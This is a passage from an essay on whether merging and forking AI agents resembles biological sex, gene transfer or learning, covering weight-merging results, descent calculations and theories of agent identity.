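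One study examined three agents that other groups had trained from the same 7-billion-weight model, for coding, using tools and remembering long texts. Reinforcement learning had left much of each model almost unchanged. The coding agent differed from the base model in only 3.2% of its weights, the tool agent in 46.2% and the memory agent in 54.3%. Many changes were unique to one agent, including 40.8% of the tool agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's.

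Averaging the weights of three agents shrinks any change found in only one of them to a third of its size. This has no benefit, because the other two have no competing change to balance. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding only one agent's unique changes to the base model. Performance in that agent's field improved a lot, and performance in other fields barely fell. When they reduced the same changes to a third, much of the improvement disappeared.

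Their method, RAM, keeps a change in full if only one agent made it and averages the changes that two or more agents made. This brings weight merging close to the three-way merge of text files, except that it averages a conflict instead of reporting it. A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unique changes, to make up for what averaging takes from the shared ones. The multiplier for an agent is

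λ = 1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2)

where ρ is the number of its shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique, so its ratio is about 15, the cap applies and λ is 1.2. The memory agent's ratio is about 1.1, which gives 1.11.

The table shows the average score over twelve measures, four from each field.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 48.70 |
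| Best single specialist (memory) | 57.77 |
| Weight averaging | 58.28 |
| TIES | 60.02 |
| Best existing merging method | 63.33 |
| RAM | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 66.55 |

The best single specialist is a weak comparison, since each agent had trained in only one field. A perfect router, which would send each task to the specialist in its field, would average 64.43. RAM roughly equals that with one model instead of three, and RAM+ is about two points better. But half of that lead comes from one tool-use measure, where RAM+ scored 70.83 and the tool specialist 58.33. The scores on that measure are all consistent with a set of 24 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks. The researchers also report RAM+ at 0.1, the setting that did best on these same measures, although the other settings they tried also beat RAM.

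RAM and RAM+ also performed best on agents built from Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights. On a general test of following instructions, RAM lowered those agents' scores by 2.5 points, while TIES lowered them by more than 11 and plain averaging by only 1.1. Yuan and colleagues warn that merging many more agents would leave fewer unique changes to protect, and say they have not tested models with 70 billion weights or more.

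RAM's advantage may also depend on how the agents were trained. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one agent on easier tasks and another on harder tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using adapters instead of changing the whole model. For comparison, McClendon also trained a single agent on both sets of tasks, which Yuan and colleagues couldn't do because their agents came from separate projects.

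On 168 new tasks, the jointly trained agent solved 16.1%, the RAM+ merge 15.5%, the TIES merge 14.3% and the untrained base 6.6%. None of the differences among the trained agents was statistically significant. An adapter tends to change nearly all the weights it covers, because its update is the product of two dense matrices. The two agents therefore changed mostly the same weights, though in almost unrelated directions. RAM+ protects changes unique to one agent, but there were few of these, so it treated most changes as shared and averaged them, much as TIES did.

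The models did differ on a finer score, the share of each task's checks that an agent passed. Joint training scored 0.539, RAM+ 0.459 and TIES 0.446. McClendon advises against reading much into this, because the merges did worse than the harder-task specialist on this score but slightly better on completed tasks. He trained each model only once, and about a third of the test tasks were too hard for any of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

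## How merging changes lines of descent

The table answers the same four questions for every case, and includes forking for comparison.

| Case | Individuals in and out | What passes | Direction | Must the partners be kin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell division, or forking an agent | 1 in, 2 out | Everything | Parent to offspring | There is no partner |
| Sea squirt fusion | 2 in, 1 body out | Whole stem cells | Both ways, often unequally | They must share a recognition allele |
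| *Neurospora* fusion | 2 in, 1 body out | Whole nuclei | Both ways, often unequally | Their recognition genes must be compatible |
| Conjugation | 2 in, 2 out, one changed | A plasmid, sometimes a stretch of chromosome | One-way | Not for a plasmid, usually for chromosomal genes |
| Merging memory files | 2 in, 1 out, or 3 if both originals keep running | Nearly all of both memories | From both into the new agent | A three-way merge needs a common ancestor, a union does not |
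| Copying a skill with SkillFlow | 2 in, 2 out, one changed | One function | One-way | No |
| Sending a claim through MELD | 2 in, 2 out, one changed | One claim | One-way | No, but both need the group's key |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 2 in, 4 out, counting the parents | Patches and task records | Both ways | Both come from one archive |
| Hybridization in the Mendel system | 2 in, 3 out, counting the parents | The record of one task | One-way | Both come from one archive and have tried the same task |
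| Averaging adapters | 2 or more in, 1 out, plus any originals kept | Every weight change, diluted | From all into the new model | They need the same frozen base model |
| Routing between adapters | 2 or more in, 1 system out | Nothing | None | They need the same frozen base model |

Routing comes closest to a fused sea squirt colony, since it doesn't mix the contents of the two assistants. Merging memory files or averaging adapters also turns two assistants into one, but if the firm keeps the originals running alongside the merged assistant, the result looks more like two parents and a child.

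That comparison also has a weakness. In sexual species each parent passes on half of its genome, so a child has about as many genes as either parent, but the merged assistant gets nearly everything from both. Its file has 50 lines, while the two original files had 46 and 43, and it will keep growing with each merge unless something removes notes. Averaging weights has the opposite problem, because the model stays the same size while each specialist's changes shrink.

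Copying a skill, sending a claim and hybridization all resemble bacterial conjugation, because the donor keeps what it passes on. Hybridization resembles it least, because the recipient gets none of the donor's code. A child in Group-Evolving Agents gets its code by both descent and transfer, as if a bacterium conjugated while dividing.

Transfers between agents also have no natural size limit. Conjugation rarely moves a whole chromosome, but the sales copy could replace its entire memory with the accounts copy's. The result would be the same as if the firm had deleted the sales copy and forked the accounts copy.

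### From a tree to a network

When agents only fork, their ancestry forms a tree. Each agent has one parent, so tracing back from any agent gives a single path, and the paths of two related agents meet at their most recent common ancestor. A merged agent has two parents, so its path splits in two, and each branch may split again at an earlier merge. The ancestry then forms a network, though every link still runs forward in time because no agent can be its own ancestor. Doolittle objected to a tree of life because gene transfer also gives bacteria more than one line of ancestry, although bacteria usually acquire a few genes at a time and a merge joins two whole memories.

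Some merges create a network of descent without mixing lineages. Suppose the firm splits its assistant into two copies every Monday and merges them every Friday. Each week doubles the number of routes back to the original, so there are 1,024 after ten weeks. But only 31 versions of the assistant have existed, all in one lineage that repeatedly splits and rejoins. Letta's background helpers and the branches in Git Context Controller work like this. Merging changes the ancestry of a whole population only when it joins agents whose lines have been separate for longer.

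### The last common ancestor of 1,000 agents

Suppose that in each generation 1,000 new agents replace the previous 1,000, and each new agent copies one old agent chosen at random. How many generations back is the most recent agent from which all the present ones descend?

Any two agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a parent, so their lines take 1,000 generations on average to meet. With k separate lines there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could meet, so the average wait for the next meeting is about

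1,000 / (k(k − 1)/2) = 2,000 / (k(k − 1))

The waits from 1,000 lines down to one add up to 2,000 × (1 − 1/1,000), or about 2,000 generations. About half of that is the wait for the last two lines to meet.

Now let each new agent merge two old ones chosen at random. A generation of 1,000 agents has 2,000 parents to choose, so an old agent has two children on average. Its descendants number about two, then four, then eight, and ten doublings make 1,024. The doubling slows down as descendants begin to merge with each other. If a share x of the agents descends from a particular ancestor, the share in the next generation is

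1 − (1 − x)²

because an agent falls outside the family only if both its parents do. The last few agents therefore take some extra generations to reach. On the other hand, a few of the 1,000 possible ancestors get a head start by having many more than two children. These effects roughly cancel, and in large populations the last common ancestor lies close to log₂ n generations back, where n is the population size. For 1,000 agents that is about 10. For a million agents it is about 20, compared with two million when each has one parent.

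A little further back, at about 1.77 log₂ n generations (18 for this population), every agent is an ancestor either of all the present agents or of none. About 80% are ancestors of all. The other 20% had no children, or their descendants soon died out.

Merging changes how many agents have living descendants, and this is a bigger change than the one in how recently the common ancestor lived. Natural selection can also give a clonal population a recent common ancestor, as it usually did among the agents in the simulated market. But that ancestor is the only agent of its generation with living descendants, and whatever the other 999 learned by themselves is lost. When each agent has two parents, about 800 of the 1,000 agents from 18 generations ago have living descendants, and each of those 800 is an ancestor of every living agent.

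Real agents would not choose partners at random, but in models of human ancestry, a recent common ancestor still appears when people mostly choose partners from their own group. Rare merging pushes the common ancestor further back than this preference does. If only one new agent in ten has two parents, an agent has 1.1 children on average, and the last common ancestor lies roughly a hundred generations back, which is still far fewer than 2,000.

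### The descent of a single note

An agent may inherit nothing from some of its ancestors. Suppose an entry can have only one value, such as the payment deadline, and each merge takes it from one of the two parents at random. Each copy of the entry then has a single line of descent, as if every agent had one parent. All 1,000 present copies trace back to one agent about 2,000 generations ago, although the agents themselves share an ancestor from about 10 generations ago. The reminder time has its own line of descent, probably leading to a different agent. Genes in sexual species behave the same way.

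Notes that don't exclude each other can spread much faster. Under a union merge, an agent has a note if either parent had it, so the note reaches every descendant of the agent that wrote it. In a population of 1,000 agents, a new note has about an 80% chance of reaching every memory, usually within about 15 generations. If each agent writes one one-line note per generation, about 800 of those 1,000 notes will eventually reach every agent, so each memory will grow by about 800 lines per generation, compared with one line without merging. A large population that merges often therefore has to discard most of what it writes, and its rules for discarding notes will matter as much as its rules for merging.

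How a merge handles the text determines whether a note can be traced. When Git merges two branches, it records both parents of the new version. It can also show which commit last changed each line, so the bank rule can be traced back through the merge to the day the accounts copy wrote it. If a language model instead combines the bank rule and the payment deadline into one new paragraph, Git still records both parents of the new version, which preserves the agent's line of descent. But it attributes the new paragraph to the merge itself, so the descent of the original notes is lost.

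Developers often "squash" a branch, which adds its changes to the main version as one ordinary commit with a single parent. The bank rule then survives word for word, but the history doesn't show that a second agent contributed it.

A rewritten note can keep its history if the system stores the source separately, as MELD and the system of Zhou and colleagues do. Code patches are easy to trace for the same reason as unchanged lines, and Weng and colleagues could identify which parents had introduced their best agent's tools. Averaging weights, however, mixes values from all the parents into every merged number, and nobody can separate the parents' contributions without the original adapters.

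Even a well-kept history can show two origins for one line in a merged file. Both copies of the assistant recorded the accountant's new email address, each from its own inbox, and the merged file lists it once.

### Does the merged agent continue either fork?

A record of descent shows which agents a merged agent came from, but not whether it is still one of them. This matters in practice to the firm, because the sales copy may have promised a customer a discount and the accounts copy may have the bank password.

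The developers at ClawSouls, who work on a persona file format called Soul Spec, argue in a blog post on their preprint, *Agent Identity Fork* (2026), that a merged agent is neither of the originals. If the merge keeps every memory, the agent remembers contradictory experiences. If it keeps only the memories that both forks share, the agent is coherent but loses everything that distinguished the forks, so both effectively die. A selective merge is the most practical, but the developers think that choosing what to keep amounts to deciding who the agent will be. They conclude that nobody can perfectly merge forks that have diverged in more than trivial ways, and that the result must be a new identity.

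The point about shared memories holds for the invoice assistant. The two Friday files have 38 lines in common, but these don't include the payment deadline or the reminder time, because the copies differ on both. An assistant with only those 38 lines would have less information about payments than it had on Monday.

The same reasoning, however, would imply that ordinary changes create new agents. A merged agent does not match either fork exactly, but an agent that has worked for a week does not exactly match its Monday self either, and few people would call it a new agent. It also chooses what to keep whenever it tidies its notes. If the accounts copy had learned only the bank rule, merging it into the sales copy would produce the same file as adding that one rule to the sales copy. It is hard to see why merging should create a new individual if adding the rule does not. The developers exempt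 trivial differences but give no threshold. They do propose that persona files should state how far copies may diverge before they count as distinct agents, which suggests that the boundary is partly a matter of choice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom the ClawSouls post cites on branching, also wrote about fusion. He imagined two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up seems to remember both lives. Compatible traits can coexist, while opposing ones weaken or cancel each other. In Parfit's view, what matters is how many psychological connections remain, which is a matter of degree. He thought it a mistake to insist that each original person must either survive or die. A person may even welcome losing traits they disliked.

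For memory files, we can roughly measure how much of each agent survives by counting lines. Suppose the manager settles the one conflict in favour of the accounts copy's three-day reminder. The merged file then contains all 43 of the accounts copy's lines and 44 of the sales copy's 46, or 100% and 96%. This measure is crude, because a line in SOUL.md may affect behaviour far more than a supplier's address. Averaging the weights of several specialists can preserve far less of each than merging memory files does here.

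The main difficulty with Parfit's view is that some questions need a yes or a no. The bank must either give an agent the password or withhold it, whatever the agent's degree of connection to the earlier one. If both forks keep running beside the merged agent, all three have strong connections to the same past, and degrees of connection do not settle which of them should answer the customer who was promised a discount. Parfit could reply that these questions are about responsibility, not survival, but they would still need answers.

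Zhao and Zhao count a system as the continuation of an agent if its identity record, memory and code descend traceably from that agent's, and if someone with the right to do so has authorised it to carry on. When an agent moves to a new machine, their software first *fences* the old copy, meaning it stops the copy from taking work and rejects anything the copy still tries to send. The new copy can act only after this. In one series of tests, seven agents moved to another system and back, and none of the 14 copies left behind would start again. The guarantee covers only copies that run the software properly, so a stray copy that still had a working password could ignore the fencing.

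They distinguish *replicas*, which run at the same time under a common authority, from independent forks, which get a new identity. Their theory doesn't settle how to merge diverged memories, but its rules can be extended to cover merging. Under those rules, an agent can move only if its new memory continues the old one's recorded ancestry. A three-way merge with its history intact continues both ancestries, so the merged assistant could be a legitimate successor to either copy, or to both if the firm retires them. If a language model wrote the merged file and nobody kept the earlier versions, the merged assistant would have no traceable claim to succeed either copy.

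The merged assistant's permissions need a separate decision. The sales copy reads order forms from strangers, and the accounts copy can pay bills. If the merged assistant received both sets of permissions, a forged order form might lead it to send money, which could not have happened with either copy alone. Zhao and Zhao hold that an agent should gain a capability only when someone authorises it, and that principle would make sense for merges too.

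One objection to Zhao and Zhao's view is that permission seems to settle who may act, not who is the same agent, since two agents with identical files can differ in authority alone. If the manager authorised the wrong copy by mistake, few people would say that this had changed which assistant was which. Zhao and Zhao largely accept the objection. They use "identity" in a functional sense, make no claim about personhood, and note that an unauthorised copy may answer questions about its identity correctly. Their theory is better as a rule for assigning responsibility than as an answer to Parfit.

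Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as the agent. *Persona self replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI's "self" could be one running instance, its weights or its persona, and that each choice implies a different idea of self-replication. Merging has the same ambiguity. If the two copies of the invoice assistant never changed SOUL.md, the merged assistant continues the persona of both, although it is a new running instance and the merge did not involve the weights.

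### When the group is the individual

If agents exchange material often enough, the unit that persists might be the group rather than any one member. Biologists have debated whether this is true of *biofilms*, communities of microbes that grow on a surface and are held together by a glue they make. Dental plaque is a biofilm with hundreds of species.

Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015), in *Rethinking evolutionary individuality*, argue that some biofilms with many species are *evolutionary individuals*, units on which natural selection acts. Such units must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and multiply, and their descendants must inherit it. The cells in a biofilm coordinate by releasing and detecting chemical signals, and different species do different jobs. On teeth, for example, early colonisers stick to the surface, and a later species connects them to others that cannot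 attach directly. Gene exchange also connects the species. Ereshefsky and Pedroso cite a finding that conjugation is about a thousand times more frequent in biofilms than among free-floating bacteria.

Biofilms fail most of the usual tests for reproduction. An animal starts from a single cell and has one or two parents, but a biofilm forms when cells from many older biofilms gather, so it may have dozens or hundreds. Ereshefsky and Pedroso reply that we should picture its ancestry as a network, with many parents having many offspring. They care whether traits pass on faithfully, by whatever route. They also treat individuality as a matter of degree, so a biofilm whose members cooperate closely is more of an individual than one full of competitors. One individual can be part of another, as gut biofilms are part of a mammal.

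Clarke (2016), in *Levels of selection in biofilms*, objects that biofilms inherit too little for selection to act on them. Selection requires a new biofilm to resemble its parents more than it resembles other biofilms, so traits that all biofilms have, such as the glue, don't count. Mixing many parents quickly removes the differences between biofilms. If each new biofilm draws equal numbers of cells from 100 others chosen at random, its make-up is the average of theirs, and in one generation the typical difference between biofilms falls to a tenth of what it was.

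Clarke adds that a useful new trait may depend on the other cells around it, in which case it probably stops being useful when the cell joins a different community. If the trait works in any community, as antibiotic resistance might, it is simpler to call it a trait of the cell's own lineage. She allows for exceptions, because some microbes can recognise and attach to particular species, which might repeatedly bring the same partners together. She also leaves open how much gene transfer contributes.

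For natural biofilms, Clarke's argument is stronger. Ereshefsky and Pedroso show that biofilm traits recur, but selection needs differences between biofilms that offspring inherit. Clarke writes that whole biofilms would have heritable traits only if their lineages moved to new sites together, which biologists do not see happening. Teams of agents could meet this condition more easily, because a firm can copy ten assistants and their shared memory in one operation, and the new team inherits every partnership intact. If the firm keeps the better of two such teams and copies it again, selection acts on teams. This does not apply to agents that pick up skills from a public registry, because nobody copies that whole community at once, and its boundaries are as hard to draw as those between biofilms in a mouth.

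### Relatives by future inheritance

Gene exchange also complicates the idea of kinship. In the usual theory, which goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a costly act of help can spread by natural selection if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their *relatedness*. If help costs 1 and gives 3, it can spread when r is above one third. Biologists often estimate r from common ancestors, or from how similar two individuals' genes are, and assume that an individual's genes stay the same throughout its life.

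Birch (2014), in *Gene mobility and the concept of relatedness*, points out that this assumption fails for bacteria, because a cell may lack a plasmid when a neighbour helps it but have the plasmid by the time it divides. He therefore proposes comparing the helper's genes at the moment of helping with the recipient's genes at the end of its life cycle, when it passes them on. In a later essay, he suggests treating organisms as an individual's relatives if they will have its current genes in the future, whatever their ancestry. He extends the idea to human culture, where a belief can spread to people who are not the believer's children, though he calls this speculative.

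Plasmid transfer can greatly raise relatedness at the genes the plasmid carries. Suppose a plasmid makes its host help a neighbour, and half of the carrier's neighbours that lack the plasmid acquire it before they divide. If 1% of cells have the plasmid, a carrier's neighbour ends up with it 50.5% of the time, and a non-carrier's neighbour 1% of the time. Relatedness at that gene is the difference, about 0.5, even though the two cells may have been unrelated before the transfer. According to The Brains Blog's *3. Relatedness, time and bacteria*, Tatiana Dimitriu and colleagues found in experiments that plasmid transfer raises relatedness, and that a plasmid that makes its hosts produce something useful to their neighbours can spread faster than one that does not.

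Scott, West and colleagues, in *Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?*, show theoretically why the effect may not last. Once 90% of the cells have the plasmid, a carrier's neighbour ends up with it 95% of the time and a non-carrier's neighbour 90% of the time, so relatedness has dropped to 0.05. That is too low to favour help that takes 1 unit of fitness from the helper and gives the recipient 3. They conclude that plasmids evolve to be either rare and cooperative or common and uncooperative. This limits how much cooperation the mechanism can explain, and Birch calls its importance in nature an open question. The result does not show that Birch measures relatedness at the wrong time, since relatedness drops to 0.05 on his measure too.

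A more serious objection to calling such cells relatives is that they share a future in only one gene. Helping lowers the fitness of the helper's whole chromosome, but its other genes get nothing in return. Clarke expects cooperation on this basis to be unstable because it harms the rest of the genome. *The Gossip Paradox* (2020) reaches a similar result with mathematical models and simulations, in which "secretive" genes that restrict transfer do better than sharing ones under a wide range of conditions. Birch's measure therefore gives a separate answer for each gene, and two cells can be close relatives at one gene and unrelated at all the others.

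Whether the objection applies to agents depends on how much they exchange. If the firm plans to merge its two assistants on Friday, the merged agent will have nearly every note that either one has. On Birch's measure, the two are therefore close relatives in almost everything, and time that one spends helping the other is unlikely to be wasted. Two forks that split on Monday and will never merge share only the notes they had then and whatever both happen to learn later. If agents copy only single skills, the case is much like the plasmid's. The donor's other notes gain nothing, and a competitor gets better at its job. If the firm then copies only the highest-scoring agents, an assistant whose memory included a rule against sharing its code could leave more copies than one that gave its code away.

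## Whether merging makes a forking population sexual

A population of agents that only fork is clonal, since each agent inherits from one parent. Once some agents merge, we could reasonably describe the population in three ways. Merging could be a form of sex, because it combines what two lineages learned in one descendant. It could be occasional transfer, as in bacteria that swap a few genes but still multiply by dividing. Or it could be learning, if agents reproduce only by forking and learn from each other between forks.

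### The case that merging is sex

Gilestro makes the fullest case that merging is sexual. He treats retraining a model on one parent's output as asexual reproduction and merging as the sexual alternative. Geneticists have long argued that asexual lines tend to decay, because once every individual has lost something, no copy remains to rebuild it from, and the losses accumulate. They call this *Muller's ratchet*. In Gilestro's simulations, a line of models that had adopted its own impoverished output as its standard never recovered what it had lost, however much real data it then received. Merging with another lineage can restore a lost item if that lineage still has it.

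In another simulation, 60 agents with 12 genes each adapted over 80 generations. The genes interacted, so the best version of one depended on the others. Agents that recombined came close to the best possible combination, while those that could not recombine got stuck on poorer ones. The simulation bred many offspring from each pair and kept the best, so the recombination was not blind. Gilestro notes that the size of the effect depends on settings he did not vary.

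Together with the merged adapters that beat their parents, this is good evidence that a merge can do for models what mating does for organisms. It is weaker evidence about populations. Gilestro's table of correspondences lists two predictions as untested in real language models, that merging skills which depend on each other harms the offspring and that the choice of partners matters as it does in nature. A third prediction failed. In genetic theory, selection should eliminate recombination when it no longer brings any benefit, but the lineages' refusals to merge did not track what they could gain from their partners.

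### The case that merging is occasional transfer

Many organisms have sex only occasionally. Hasan and Ness (2020) studied one such organism, a single-celled alga, in *Recombination Rate Variation and Infrequent Sex Influence Genetic Diversity in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They point out that when sex is infrequent, genes can still be inherited together even if each mating shuffles them thoroughly, and that nobody knows how often sex occurs in most such species. *Beyond recombination* gives the example of rotifers that clone themselves until a cue such as crowding switches them to sex, though some of their clones have permanently lost that ability.

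A firm that forks its assistants every day and merges a few of them each month might have a population like this. Whether such rare merging matters can be calculated, but no published study of agents seems to have done so. The calculation below is original and uses the textbook rule for two genes.

Suppose a share m of new agents come from merging two agents chosen at random, and the rest are plain copies. A merged agent takes each entry, such as the payment deadline, from either parent with equal chance. Now take two entries that tend to occur together, and let D be their linkage disequilibrium. Copying preserves the pairing. So does a merge in which both entries happen to come from the same parent, which is half of all merges. In the other half, the entries come from two unrelated agents, so they occur together only as often as chance would have it. The association therefore shrinks by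 the same factor in each generation:

D_next = (1 − m/2) × D

The table shows the percentage of the original association that remains.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.02 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| m = 0.2 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 39 | 35 |
| m = 1 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

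When every birth is a merge, the association halves each generation, just as it does for genes on different chromosomes in a fully sexual species. When one birth in five is a merge, about a third of it remains after ten generations and an eighth after twenty. With one in fifty, it takes about 69 generations to fall by half. There is no threshold at which the population becomes sexual, so the second description fits better than the first. But this also means a population of mostly copied agents can become well mixed over time.

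Transferring a few entries has the same effect, more slowly. If an agent takes a share f of its entries from a donor and keeps the rest, two of its entries come from different agents with probability 2f(1 − f), so the association is multiplied by 1 − 2f(1 − f)m each generation. An even merge has f = 1/2. If every new agent took 5% of its entries from a random donor, 37% of the association would remain after ten generations, almost the same as when one birth in five is an even merge. An agent that takes all its entries from the donor mixes nothing, because it is a fork of the donor.

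These figures assume that partners are unrelated, but most agents that merge today are closely related. In plants that fertilise themselves, inbreeding multiplies the effect of recombination by 1 − F, according to *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*. Here F = S/(2 − S), and S is the share of seeds that come from self-fertilisation. If S is 90%, F is about 0.82, so recombination has 18% of its usual effect. Merging would work similarly. If every new assistant came from a merge but nine merges in ten joined identical copies of one agent, 60% of the association would remain after ten generations, instead of 0.1% if all partners were unrelated.

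### What a union merge does instead

An even merge makes no entry more common. An agent whose parents each have a 10% chance of having a note will itself have a 10% chance. Under a union merge, a note becomes more common in the same way that an ancestor's share of descendants grows. If a share p of agents has the note and every birth is a merge between random partners, the share in the next generation is

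p_next = 1 − (1 − p)²

Starting from 10%, the share rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97% over five rounds. This is also an original calculation. The formula doesn't depend on the note's content, so the accounts copy's bank rule would spread at the same speed as an instruction to pay any invoice marked urgent without checking it.

Selection can stop a bad note, but it has to be strong. If every birth is a merge, each carrier of a rare note has two children on average, and both inherit it. The note then dies out only if carriers leave fewer than half as many offspring as other agents. If one birth in five is a merge, a carrier has 1.2 children, and the note dies out only if it cuts its carriers' offspring by more than 17%. A note that lowered its carriers' fitness by 7%, as the F plasmid did in Cooper's experiment, would spread whenever more than about 8% of births were merges.

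A three-way merge spreads new notes in the same way, but a lineage that has learned to distrust a note can still remove it if the note was in the merge base.

Union merging also reduces linkage disequilibrium (D), but it does this by spreading notes to nearly all agents rather than by shuffling them. If two notes are each present in 10% of agents and never in the same one, then after five rounds 93% of agents have both, and D is close to zero. There is then hardly any variation left to recombine, but a biologist who looked only at D might conclude that the population was recombining freely. Any measure of mixing therefore has to come with a measure of how much the agents still differ.

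### The missing halving step

In animals and plants, *meiosis* is the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm. *Advances in biodiversity* explains that it reduces their genetic content so that an egg and a sperm together restore the normal amount. Without this reduction, the genome would double in every generation.

A union merge is like fertilisation without meiosis, because it combines two memories without halving them first. Two unrelated memories of 40 notes make one of 80, and five rounds produce 1,280 if each merge joins memories of equal size with no notes in common. The memory grows more slowly when the notes overlap, but it still grows.

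Chromosomes come in matched pairs, and meiosis gives each egg or sperm one from every pair, so it has a complete set. The equivalent for memory files is the even merge, which goes through the topics one by one and keeps one parent's version of each, counting "no entry" as a version. Discarding a random half of each file would not guarantee a complete set. For the two Friday files, an even merge keeps the 38 lines they share, one payment deadline, one reminder time and, on average, half of the nine notes that only one copy has. The merged file therefore averages 44.5 lines, the mean of the original lengths of 46 and 43.

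The drawback is that the merged assistant has only a one in four chance of keeping both the euro note and the bank rule, and a 1 in 512 chance of keeping all nine notes. No firm would accept that from a single merge. Such odds are workable for sexual species because they have many offspring and selection favours those with good combinations. A firm could likewise make twenty merged assistants by random choice. At least one would almost certainly have both notes, and the firm could find it by testing. Gilestro's search over mixing proportions works this way for adapters, but no memory system covered here does.

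Developers are more likely to merge everything and then prune, for example by having a language model shorten the file. This controls the file's size, but the model chooses what to keep, whereas meiosis normally gives both versions of a gene the same chance of being passed on, whatever their effects. If all the firm's assistants run on the same model, they will tend to make the same choices. The population's memories could then shift in one direction even if no assistant left more copies than another, as might happen in a group of people who think alike.

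### The case that merging is learning

A person who learns a useful rule from a colleague has not reproduced, and we could say the same of the sales copy when it adopts the bank rule. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009) offers a way to test this. He begins with a common-sense account of reproduction, in which a new individual comes into being, particular existing individuals are mainly responsible for it, and these parents are broadly the same kind of thing as the offspring.

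Copying one skill fails the test because no new individual appears. It resembles the action of a *prion*, a misfolded protein that makes existing normal proteins of the same type misfold too, which Godfrey-Smith considers a very dubious case of reproduction. Writing the accounts copy's notes into the running sales copy fails for the same reason. But if the firm starts a new assistant from the merged file and leaves both originals running, all three conditions hold. The merged file could be identical in both cases, so the result depends on what the firm does with the file, not on how it merged the text.

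If the firm instead deletes the originals, the merged assistant still has two definite parents, but two agents have become one. Godfrey-Smith notes that some biologists prefer the word "multiplication" for what evolution requires, because it suggests more than replacing one individual with another. By that standard the merge is not reproduction, because the assistants multiply by forking and each merge reduces their number.

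On the philosopher James Griesemer's account, agents do not reproduce at all, because offspring must contain material from their parents and copying a file to another computer moves no matter. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses such as HIV clearly have parents and evolve, even though the infected cell makes every part of the new virus. He also rejects the idea that offspring must be genetically new, since bacteria would then seldom reproduce. His own account requires only that we know "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins. He accepts that reproduction has no sharp boundary with growth or transformation.

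The learning view is strongest on that condition. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) argues that human culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation. Inheritance requires that influence run one way, from ancestor to descendant, and that we can tell which ancestors influenced which descendants, and how much. Nettle imagines one researcher suggesting a theory to another, who drafts a paper, hears an objection from the first and revises it. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor. People also learn from a great many others, and Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all.

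Large teams of agents can be like this. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, the agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones for about 88 hours. Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution because it generated variants and kept the good ones. But if thousands of agents read each other's findings throughout, it would be hard to name the parents of any one finding, and Nettle's description of dialogue fits at least as well.

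A population can recombine even if the exchange itself is not reproduction. Conjugation creates no new cell, but the recipient passes the new gene to its descendants when it divides. Recombination in the population depends on whether copies inherit the acquired item, and every later fork of the sales copy will inherit the bank rule.

Agents can also meet Nettle's conditions more easily than people can. If each saved version of an assistant counts as an individual, a two-way conversation becomes a chain of one-way steps, because each version can draw only on earlier ones, and a version history can record which. Nettle considers a similar approach for songs, treating each performance, rather than the singer, as the individual. He thinks this works up to a point, as long as each performance traces back to a few earlier ones. The difficulty returns when an assistant draws on many sources, such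 as a public registry or a pool of many users' lessons.

Learning can be a form of inheritance. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* sets out the view that evolution needs offspring to resemble their parents, whether or not genes cause the resemblance. On that view, a norm learned from "cultural parents" counts as inherited.

Nettle's argument leaves one problem that the reply does not remove. He uses the Price equation, which divides any change between two generations into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission:

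w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait, w is the number of descendants an individual influences, and bars mark averages. The first term on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more descendants. The second is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by w. It is often not zero in culture, but in genetics it is usually about zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully, meiosis gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, and mutations are random with respect to need.

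Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In a third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot some of the details. Songs became simpler at nearly the same pace in all three, even though selection favoured complicated songs in the third.

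The union merge belongs with the second version. Let z be 1 for an agent that has a note and 0 for one that doesn't. Each agent has two children on average, so w̄ is 2. The note's share rises from 0.10 to 0.19, so the left side is 0.18. If carriers have no more children than other agents, the selection term is zero and transmission accounts for the full 0.18. A firm that watched the note become common could easily conclude that it was useful, even though the merge rule alone had spread it.

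So the learning view describes single exchanges well, and it is a useful warning against attributing every trend to selection. It is less convincing for a whole population that copies its members after they have learned.

### Which agent populations mix?

A population of agents would resemble a recombining species if separate lineages repeatedly exchanged material, selection acted on the results, and associations between inherited items broke down as predicted. The table compares the systems covered so far.

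| System | Exchange | Selection between lineages | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git Context Controller | Repeated, between branches of one agent | No | Programming problems solved |
| GitOfThoughts | One merge of two workers' placeholder lessons | No | Conflicts that Git reported |
| SkillFlow, with three agents | Repeated, one function at a time | No | Running time |
| MELD | Repeated, one claim at a time | No | Duplicates, contradictions and agreement between memories |
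| Group-Evolving Agents | Every round, between two parents | Yes | Test scores and the spread of nine tool-level changes |
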